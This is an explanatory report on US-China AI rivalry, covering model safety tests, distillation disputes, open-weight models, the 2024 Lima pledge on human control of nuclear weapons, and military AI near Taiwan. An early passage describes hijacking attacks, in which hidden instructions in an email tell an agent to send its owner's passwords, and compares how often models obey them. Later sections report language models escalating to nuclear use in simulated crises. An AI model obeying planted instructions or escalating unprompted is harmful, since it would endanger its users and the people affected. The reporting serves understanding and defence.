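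In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, an email might tell the agent to send its owner's passwords to a stranger. CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, resisted all the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried, though it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI developed specially. Resistance to hijacking therefore varies among Chinese models, and the DeepSeek result is a poor guide to the best of them in late 2026.

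GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused when CAISI told it to build attacks that exploit software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models tested. For any open-weight model, such results show only the minimum danger, because users can remove the safeguards.

To measure censorship, CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often their answers contained party talking points. In Chinese, R1 scored 9.3% and an updated version released in May 2025 scored 25.7%. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. CAISI ran the models on its own servers, so the censorship was in the weights, not in a filter on a Chinese website.

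CNAS concludes from this that ideological alignment is deepening with every new model, but the figures don't show that. The rise comes from two versions of one DeepSeek model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as the newer version six months later, and an Alibaba model scored only 14%. Censorship is a serious problem in a history lesson but may never come up when a programmer uses the same model. Still, one worrying finding suggests it could affect programming too. The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 20% to 30%.

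The Commerce Department also promotes American technology, so readers have reason to check CAISI's work for bias. CAISI publishes its method, and it reproduced some of the developers' own scores to make sure it was running their models properly. It has also reported results that favour Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's low cost. But when it measured hacking ability, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so part of the American lead it found is in abilities that ordinary customers cannot use.

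### Training on rivals' outputs

American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap partly by distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

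OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. By mid-2026 Anthropic and Google had reported similar attacks, and the three American companies had named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in their reports, according to CNAS. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models, Just Security reports.

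DeepSeek gave a partial reply in a September 2025 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Detailed public replies from Moonshot and MiniMax to the 2026 accusations are hard to find.

Outsiders can do little to check the American companies' accusations of distillation, because the companies hold the records of who used their models. They also compete with the companies they accuse. Still, several have reported the same practice, and it would help explain how laboratories with far fewer chips stay within months of the leaders. Distillation might also explain some of the weaknesses in Chinese models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests for hacking. A plausible reason is that American companies block many answers about building cyberattacks,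 leaving rivals less to copy.

If distillation matters as much as the companies say, the current gap is a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories could do alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish abilities that China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling or espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A Chinese laboratory that relied mostly on copying would soon run short of new abilities to copy, while one that relied on its own research could catch up. They single out distillation because they think it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

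### The case for cheap open models

Open weights worry security officials but are very useful to most users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, adapt it to its work, and keep using it for as long as it likes, because the developer cannot withdraw or change it. UK AISI recognises these benefits and uses open weights in some of its safety research.

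The other attraction of Chinese models is price. UK AISI calculated that hacking tasks both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The saving is much smaller against a cheap American model. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar abilities, depending on the test.

Many American developers have adopted Chinese models. In early 2026, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a service many start-ups use to access different companies' models, were all Chinese. According to CNAS, the American programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have built in models from Zhipu. Williams warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (September 2026) that the US strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could be losing ground to these cheaper Chinese models.

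Whether this amounts to dangerous dependence varies with the user. A start-up can change models with modest effort, but a large company or ministry may find switching slow and expensive. Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded model, so an open Chinese model is safer in this respect than a closed model from any country. Beijing's leverage would come from later versions and from licences. Just Security notes, for instance, that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to AI models and have over $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Remler opposes a simple ban because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and prefers public testing followed by restrictions based on the results.

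Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue in RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that Washington should compete by giving more support to American open models, adjusting its export controls and encouraging companies to adopt permissive licences. They see open models as a source of influence abroad, and the US and Chinese governments' AI plans now both call for them.

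Better American open models would give foreign governments and start-ups an alternative to Chinese ones, and would probably carry less Chinese censorship. But they would do little to prevent misuse, because if an American open-weight model could hack as well as Kimi K3, criminals could download it and remove its safeguards just as easily.

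## The fear that AI would be given control of nuclear weapons

Outsiders cannot test nuclear command systems as they can open-weight models. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, writes in the Brookings essays that around 2020 serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were almost convinced that the other country was putting AI on or near the nuclear "button". Edelman names none of these officials, so the claim rests on one participant's account.

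AI at the time often failed on unfamiliar data, and engineers could not explain its outputs. This made the suspicion frightening but also odd, because each side was assuming that the other would trust its nuclear arsenal to software that experts everywhere considered unreliable.

### The unofficial talks

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, paid for it. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several participants said that the group published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely.

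Early on, each team wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said that the memos weakened the case for rushing military AI into service, because each team could see that the other understood the dangers.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI accident could have happened to either country. The first set included nuclear weapons. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also spent years on a glossary and published it in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that discussing phrases such as "meaningful human control" showed where the two sides' ideas of risk differed.

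Edelman argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks depend on mutual interest, because neither government trusts the other, and that they let experts explore ideas that governments can later disown. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who led the American team, said that participants in the dialogue agreed on human control of nuclear launches before the two presidents endorsed it.

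The US government was also working towards the same idea by itself, as former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire recount in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended limits in 2021. When McGuire proposed that year that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon staff found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. A version of his proposal still went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and American officials spent about two years seeking one from China. The unofficial talks may have prepared Beijing to agree, but the public record doesn't show how much they mattered.

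Agreement looked unlikely until late in the process. In July 2024, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) called a formal pact on keeping humans in nuclear command "highly implausible". That autumn, China declined to sign a Seoul conference text that included a similar principle.

### One sentence, published separately

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The two governments issued no joint document, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same phrase in English in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A few hours later, its spokesperson gave a longer account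 in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the pledge in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

| Text | Human control over nuclear use | Caution about military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The presidents "affirmed" the need for it | Included |
| Main Chinese readout | They "stressed" the need for it | Left out |
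| Chinese spokesperson's account | They "affirmed" the need for it | Included |
| Xinhua report | They "stressed" the need for it, "instead of AI" | Left out |

Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. The link is implied by the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI, and only Xinhua stated it explicitly. The texts do not define "control" or provide for inspections.

Some commentators have overstated the pledge. Edelman calls it a joint statement, and Patricia Kim, also of Brookings, wrote that the two countries had pledged to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems. Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, would not call it an agreement, though he considered getting the same sentence into both readouts a win.

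### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a leader learns of an attack and can order the use of nuclear weapons. For the United States, Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The sequence from a possible attack to a launch has roughly six steps:

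| Step | What happens | What AI does or could do | Does the 2024 sentence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars detect heat or movement | Separate signals from noise | No |
| Warning | Crews and software judge whether it is a missile | Recognise launches and reject false alarms | No |
| Assessment | Officers work out the source, size and target of the attack | Combine reports from many sources | No |
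| Advice | Advisers present choices and likely results | Suggest targets and predict the enemy's response | No |
| Decision | The leader chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Replace the leader's choice | Yes |
| Order | Crews verify the order and carry it out | Guide weapons that find their own targets | Unclear |

Vaddi's example shows why the last step is unclear. A president might approve a plan to destroy an enemy's missile launchers, and autonomous weapons already in the region might then choose which launchers to hit. A person would have decided to use nuclear weapons without deciding on each strike. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way. Vaddi says that Congress has asked for "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions, which goes further than the Lima sentence.

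The 2022 American policy was also broader than the sentence China accepted two years later, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American policy promised a human role in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, so it also covered warning and advice.

Experts in both countries expect AI to be used in the steps that the sentence doesn't cover. McGuire thinks reading the policy as "no AI" in nuclear command is a serious mistake, because AI could greatly improve early warning. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua likewise calls a complete ban unrealistic. Sun proposes that the two governments break nuclear operations into steps and look for acceptable limits on AI at each one.

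Analysts disagree about how far AI has already been built into nuclear command systems. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already part of some of these systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. A few months later, the retired general Jack Shanahan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into them. He and the workshop participants may mean different things by AI, since pattern-recognition software has helped process sensor data for years. Secrecy prevents outsiders from settling the matter.

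### Why a machine is unlikely to launch by itself

When reporters asked about the Lima pledge, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Leaders have little reason to do so. McGuire argues that automating the first decision to use nuclear weapons would spare a president a few stressful minutes but would add a large new risk. The United States also has a line of successors in case an attack kills the president, and it expects its officers to obey a valid order.

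AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar case about China, where only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, may order a launch. The article argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to hand big decisions to anyone or anything else.

The Soviet Union set a partial precedent with Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system built to make retaliation possible even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Russia still has it. McGuire attributes the system to Moscow's doubts about whether its forces would carry out an order and its fear of losing its leadership. The fear of losing leaders complicates the argument about Xi. A ruler who shares launch authority with no one will not want to share it with a machine, but an enemy could paralyse such a country by killing one person.

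There is no public evidence that China is building a Dead Hand, or that either government was automating its launch decision around 2020, when officials suspected it. The fear exaggerated what the two countries were doing, but it is sensible to ban such a system before anyone wants one.

### Warning and advice

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because he didn't trust the new system. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds. The World Economic Forum (2018) used the incident to introduce a RAND study of AI and nuclear war. The Soviet Union would have been following the Lima statement throughout, since people controlled the decision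 to use nuclear weapons, but the danger came from the false warning they received.

War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI, properly used, could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning. But people also trust better systems more, which can make each false alarm more likely to lead to a launch. Suppose a warning system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a launch. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.01. If AI cuts the false alarms to one, but officers rely on the system so much that this alarm has a 1-in-50 chance of leading to a launch, the expected number doubles to 0.02. If the chance rises only to 1 in 200, it is 0.005, half the original figure.

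These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They illustrate why accuracy tests alone are not enough to determine whether AI makes warning safer, since the result also depends on how crews behave. After interviewing 32 experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reported a concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient if technology undermines the information that person receives.

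Shanahan is most concerned about AI outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of Chinese missile movements, and the summary might omit that the unit was on a scheduled exercise. The president's advisers might then receive the assessment without knowing that AI had been used. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Qi Haotian, writing in the Tsinghua collection, also thinks the hardest problem is AI embedded at many points among people and machines, rather than AI control of nuclear launch.

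Vaddi and McGuire are less worried about some of this. Vaddi thinks scholars may have paid slightly too much attention to hacking risks, given how little AI has been used for nuclear advice so far. McGuire points out that AI can also detect fakes. On advice, though, McGuire cites recent studies in which AI models playing war games used nuclear weapons much more readily than people did. Vaddi cautions that the result depends on what a game is designed to test, and McGuire expects that newer models may behave differently.

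CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which Kahl co-wrote, looks beyond command systems to the balance of nuclear forces and to conventional weapons that could set off a nuclear crisis. It argues that the risk of each use of AI depends on the role people play, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. By this standard, a program that sorts satellite images is fairly safe if the analysts using it also have radar data, but would be much more dangerous as the only source of warning.

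The balance between attack and defence matters most for submarines and mobile missiles, which a country relies on to retaliate after a first strike. If AI could find them in sensor data, the country might feel pressure in a crisis to use them before losing them. McGuire doubts that huge submarines can stay hidden for the next five to ten years, while Vaddi doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent. The Lima sentence would not reduce this danger, since human leaders could feel that pressure and decide to launch the weapons themselves.

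### China's move towards launching on warning

For decades, China kept a small nuclear force and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. A false alarm was less dangerous under that plan because China's leaders could wait to see whether anything exploded. The Pentagon now believes China is preparing to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, an option the United States has long had.

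According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos, very likely to support a counterstrike launched on such a warning. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with about 3,700 in the United States. In December 2024, China fired several missiles in quick succession, which the Heritage Foundation cites as a sign that it can launch from silos quickly enough for such a counterstrike.

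These are American estimates, but the Chinese government has confirmed the general direction. In a white paper quoted by the Miami Herald, it said it was improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response.

A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China. If the alert takes four minutes and launching takes five, Chinese leaders have about 21 minutes to confirm the attack, reach Xi and decide. A submarine missile that arrives in 15 minutes would leave them six minutes. If officers need five of those minutes to assess the attack and AI needs one, using AI would give Xi five minutes to think instead of one.

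Vaddi makes this argument for AI in the American system, where even a few extra minutes could allow a more careful decision. But fast assessment could also persuade a government that launching on warning is practical when it would otherwise have waited. The Pentagon's findings on satellites, radars and silos do not show whether China uses AI for this purpose.

American practice is somewhat better documented. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making while keeping the AI subordinate to people. Congress has encouraged AI that combines data from sensors and intelligence. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson has since confirmed that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

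### How much the pledge is worth

Inspectors could not verify the pledge, because a government could install launch software, or remove it before a visit, without any visible change. The pledge also required little of either side, because neither is known to have wanted to give AI control of nuclear weapons. A government that secretly planned to do so would probably have made the same pledge.

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has such a plan. Suppose also that China would agree to the sentence 95% of the time if it had no plan, and 80% of the time if it had one, because the promise is easy to make. China's agreement at Lima should then lower the analyst's estimate only slightly, to about 8.6%, while a refusal should have raised it to about 31%.

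Shanahan warns that the mere perception of AI in another country's nuclear command could be destabilising. Edelman described the same problem, and it is a good reason to have sought the pledge. Sullivan himself argued that two nuclear powers with advanced AI ran a long-term risk if they could agree on almost nothing about nuclear weapons or AI.

Beijing's agreement was also unusual because, according to McGuire, China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. Dawn reported that official arms talks had briefly resumed and then stalled. Edelman saw the sentence as a small break in China's long reluctance to discuss its nuclear posture. It did not slow the growth of China's arsenal or restart the arms talks, and Sullivan did not present it as arms control. Participants in a meeting of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) thought even non-binding commitments like this could reduce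 risk and encourage dialogue.

Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would honour his predecessor's pledge, but it has survived at least in spirit. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability*, points out that the Chinese readout of the September 2026 summit includes a broader line about keeping AI under human control.

A promise about early-warning systems would be more useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that Washington and Beijing might agree on human involvement in these systems. Such an agreement would address the kind of error Petrov faced, but each government would have to discuss a system that it keeps secret to protect it from attack.

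The United States can take some precautions without an agreement with China. For systems close to nuclear decisions, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), funded by the Future of Life Institute, recommends independent reviews, records of what AI systems did, and tests with human operators. The United States is already replacing much of its nuclear command equipment, so it could include these checks now. The replacement work has so far received less outside scrutiny than the new missiles and bombers, according to the Federation's *On the Precipice* (2026).

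## Military AI in a crisis over Taiwan

The Lima pledge covers only nuclear weapons, but a war over Taiwan would probably begin with aircraft, ships and conventional missiles. Taiwan governs itself, Beijing claims it, and the United States arms it without promising to fight for it. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) describes three ways China might use force: an invasion, missile strikes or a blockade. According to the department, China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This deadline for readiness doesn't show that Beijing has decided to attack.

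### What each military wants from AI

In the Brookings essays, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon expects AI to matter to both militaries by about 2030 for intelligence, managing battles and directing swarms of robots.

Intelligence here mostly means finding targets. A radar satellite might detect a large ship, a second satellite might pick up radio signals, and a drone might photograph a ship an hour later. Software estimates whether all three have found the same ship and where it will be when a missile arrives. Speed matters because an aircraft carrier sailing at 30 knots moves about 55 km in an hour. China had more than 359 surveillance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, and people cannot look through all their images. American forces have the same problem when they look for Chinese landing ships and mobile missile launchers.

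The second use is air and missile defence. O'Hanlon thinks China could fire at least ten times as many missiles and drones at Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam as Iran fired at Israel in 2024. For example, a base with 100 interceptors might face 300 approaching objects, 90 of which would hit something valuable. If software identified those 90 correctly, the base would have enough interceptors, but if it also mistook 30 decoys for real missiles, the base would be 20 short. O'Hanlon believes human battle managers could not make so many choices in time.

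Both sides also want large numbers of drones that need few operators. In the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, a project called Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, according to LexBlog. *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Taiwan's legislature also passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) for uncrewed systems. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a study of Chinese military writing from 2019 to 2024, found that China had lagged in swarm research and meant to speed up, partly because it felt threatened by American progress.

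The PLA's main operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", combines these uses. The Department of Defense describes it as using AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military system and then combining forces to strike them. A weak point might be a radar, communications link or command post whose loss would leave many other units blind.

### What the PLA has requested, bought and fielded

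The best public evidence of the PLA's plans comes from its purchasing notices. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help select and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese.

Many of the PLA's requests closely fit a war over Taiwan. Units wanted software to recognise submarines by sound, improve the homing of torpedoes, track ships with several kinds of sensor and see through camouflage. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for programs that would read news and social media, predict political events and help commanders plan a response. Probasco and colleagues write that such decision-support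 systems appeal to the PLA particularly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement.

Most budgets were small, and deadlines were often only three to six months. This suggests the PLA was trying many ideas cheaply and expected some to fail. The requests don't show what worked. Probasco and colleagues left out the source documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

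Contract notices are stronger evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* notes that *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used 2,857 award notices from the same two years to study who wins this work. State-owned defence companies lead, but newer suppliers have a substantial share. The two collections don't match requests to contracts, so the 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards can't be used to calculate a success rate.

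Requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models are easily mistaken for proof of military use. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that the PLA had sought such tools in dozens of purchasing documents over the previous six months. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, said it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* goes further and describes the PLA as "actively adopting" commercial language models, but it also cites only requests. These requests prove demand, and probably some experiments, but the PLA would produce the same paperwork for a tool that summarises reports at a staff college as for one that plans air strikes.

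Evidence of working systems is scarcer. The Department of Defense says China is investing in and fielding low-orbit satellites that detect and track objects automatically. The boldest claim about drones comes from their manufacturer, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that CETC says one person can control 96 of its drones. In a state television video, CETC engineers said the drones could finish a mission with no signal. The institute finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian companies claim similar advances, but a company's own demonstration doesn't show how a swarm performs against jamming and gunfire.

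| Use | What the PLA has requested | Strongest public evidence beyond the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Software that combines satellite, radar, video and sonar data | The Pentagon says automated satellite tracking is entering service |
| Managing battles | Planning aids, event prediction, links between sensors and weapons | Contracts and continued investment, with no public proof of use in combat units |
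| Directing drones | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once | A manufacturer's claim of 96 drones per operator |

The United States is further ahead in the first two rows. Its Maven Smart System, which helps staff find targets and plan operations, is already in use. Large swarms are still mostly at the planning stage in both countries.

### What Chinese military writers say

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines the same subject through Chinese journal articles. It covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and had both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. The study combined reading every article, more than 800,000 characters in all, with a computer word count. Most of the articles' writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics, and many worked for military institutes or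 companies.

The writers overwhelmingly wanted China to adopt military AI quickly. Some considered it "necessary" for every army despite doubts about its safety and reliability. They mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined, mostly as a country to copy and catch up with. Interest grew sharply around 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced a strategy built on new technology and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University warned that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because a war may leave it no time to do so.

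The same writers were unimpressed by China's own progress, calling its military AI "relatively lagging behind" and the use of AI in training "relatively weak". Some put China behind Israel and Russia in practical use. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, which drew on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, found the same mixture of hope and worry. The 140-article study describes the two countries' fears of each other's progress as a security dilemma.

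Outright sceptics were rare, though Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued in 2022 that reforming the PLA around a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such views are scarce partly because of the method, since people who doubt that AI matters seldom write articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Some enthusiasts also had a commercial interest. In 2017, an engineer at CETC, which develops military AI, wrote that China urgently needed to catch up in the field. The articles end in 2022, before language models changed the debate about AI, so they are a poor guide to what PLA planners think now.

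### An aircraft is lost

On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman said he worried less about killer robots than about an ordinary accident in which a plane comes down, an air defence system with some AI in it is involved, and nobody can explain what happened.

In one possible scenario, an American patrol aircraft turns towards a Chinese destroyer to avoid a storm during a Chinese exercise near Taiwan. The ship's software, trained on recordings of practice attacks, rates the aircraft as 90% likely to be hostile. The duty officer has two minutes to decide, in which time the aircraft covers 27 km at 800 km/h. The officer hears nothing on the radio to contradict the software's rating, and so fires.

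Automation bias affected the decision because the officer was considering whether to overrule software that had usually been right. The officer made the decision, as both governments say a person should, but exercised little independent judgment. Without the software, the officer would have had to ask what the aircraft was doing, and might have noticed the storm.

Afterwards, the two governments also have little time to work out what happened. Washington knows only that an aircraft has vanished, while the captain tells Beijing that the system identified an attack. Engineers may need days to recover the data, and may never learn why the model produced the 90% figure. Beijing would have to reveal how the system works to explain itself fully, and a government might also blame a software error after a deliberate attack. Meanwhile, the United States sends fighters to protect its other patrols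 and jams Chinese radars, and Chinese warning software detects these moves as signs of an attack. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through steps that neither side meant to have that effect.

Probasco and colleagues see a related danger in programs that predict political events. If Washington moves a carrier to deter an attack, a Chinese commander's software might report the move as preparation for an attack. American diplomats have no experience choosing signals for a Chinese model, though they have decades of experience choosing them for Chinese officials.

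Talks between the two militaries would help, but they often don't happen. The PLA ignored a request for a call with America's top general in late 2024 and rejected a meeting with the defence secretary that November. The Department of Defense thinks Beijing uses military contacts as a reward or punishment. If so, they would be least available in a crisis, when they are most needed. The department also promised in its report to open more channels with the PLA, and the two governments have since announced one for AI incidents.

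Opportunities for a mistake are increasing. In 2024, about 2,771 Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves, up from 972 in 2021. If Taiwanese software wrongly classified one in 10,000 of these aircraft as attacking, it would produce a false alarm about every three and a half years at the 2024 rate. Officers who caught nine in ten false alarms would wrongly open fire about once in 36 years, while officers who trusted the software enough to catch only half would do so about once in seven years. These error rates are invented, but as with nuclear warning, the outcome depends on the officers as well as the software.

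There is good evidence that people defer to such systems. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators found that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate a trained crew's error rate. But they suggest that a short introductory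 course might lead officers to trust AI more instead of making them more careful.

The case against alarm is that lost aircraft rarely start wars. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, each government blamed the other, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days before diplomats settled the matter. Edelman made a similar point about cyberattacks. The United States has mostly kept the ability to respond to them when and how it chooses, although people expected fifteen years ago that governments would have to make every decision "at network speed". Leaders could also choose when and how to respond to an accident with AI.

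That argument is strong for a single incident in calm times but weaker for one during a blockade, when both sides already expect an attack and waiting a week for the engineers might look like giving the other side a week to prepare.

### Simulated crises

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had 214 national security experts, working in teams, play out a fictional US-China crisis over Taiwan. They then asked language models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to simulate the teams' decisions. At a high level, the models' choices largely matched the experts'. But the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model the researchers used and whether it wrote out a discussion between players before deciding.

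The simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to rehearse a crisis with simulated officials, because the outcome of a crisis often depends on which officials are involved.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, a finding relevant to a crisis in which time is short.

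These results can't show how likely a real war is. A model in a game faces no real losses, and experts in a classroom also know that nobody will die. The models' training data includes many novels and strategy books in which crises escalate. Pranay Vaddi cautioned that the results of such games also depend on their design. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Most importantly, the models in Payne's games made the decisions, while the systems that the PLA and the Pentagon are known to want would mostly advise people.

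The games are more useful as a warning about that advice. If a model recommends escalation under time pressure and the officer reading its advice is prone to automation bias, keeping a person in charge will help less than expected. A military could test for this before using a model by giving real staff officers the model's advice in an exercise and comparing their choices with those of officers who worked without it.

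### Claims of a decisive advantage

Enthusiasts in both countries say that the side with better AI will win. Pete Hegseth's "speed wins" is the American version, and some of the 140 Chinese articles predict wars in which machines kill automatically. CSET's Andrew Lohn disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), arguing that leading in AI guarantees no military benefit unless a country has worked out how the technology would produce victory. For example, a model that finds ships twice as fast is of little use to a navy that has run out of missiles.

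Integration is the most immediate obstacle. In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), Igor Mikolic-Torreira and Emelia Probasco, also of CSET, call access to data critical for military decision-support systems. A ship's radar, an air force drone and an army battery may store their information in different formats on separate networks, which could keep a model from combining it. Many systems also depend on a connection that an enemy would try to cut. The Cipher Brief notes that the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. An army project to develop AI that works with poor communications was still at an early stage in the spring of 2026.

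The PLA has not fought in decades, and never with its present equipment and organisation. It began issuing its current doctrine in 2020, replacing doctrine it had used since 1999, and corruption investigations have removed some of its most senior officers. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle and devotes a chapter to weaknesses that its enemies could exploit. The title is a Chinese expression for the bad habits of an army that has gone too long without a war.

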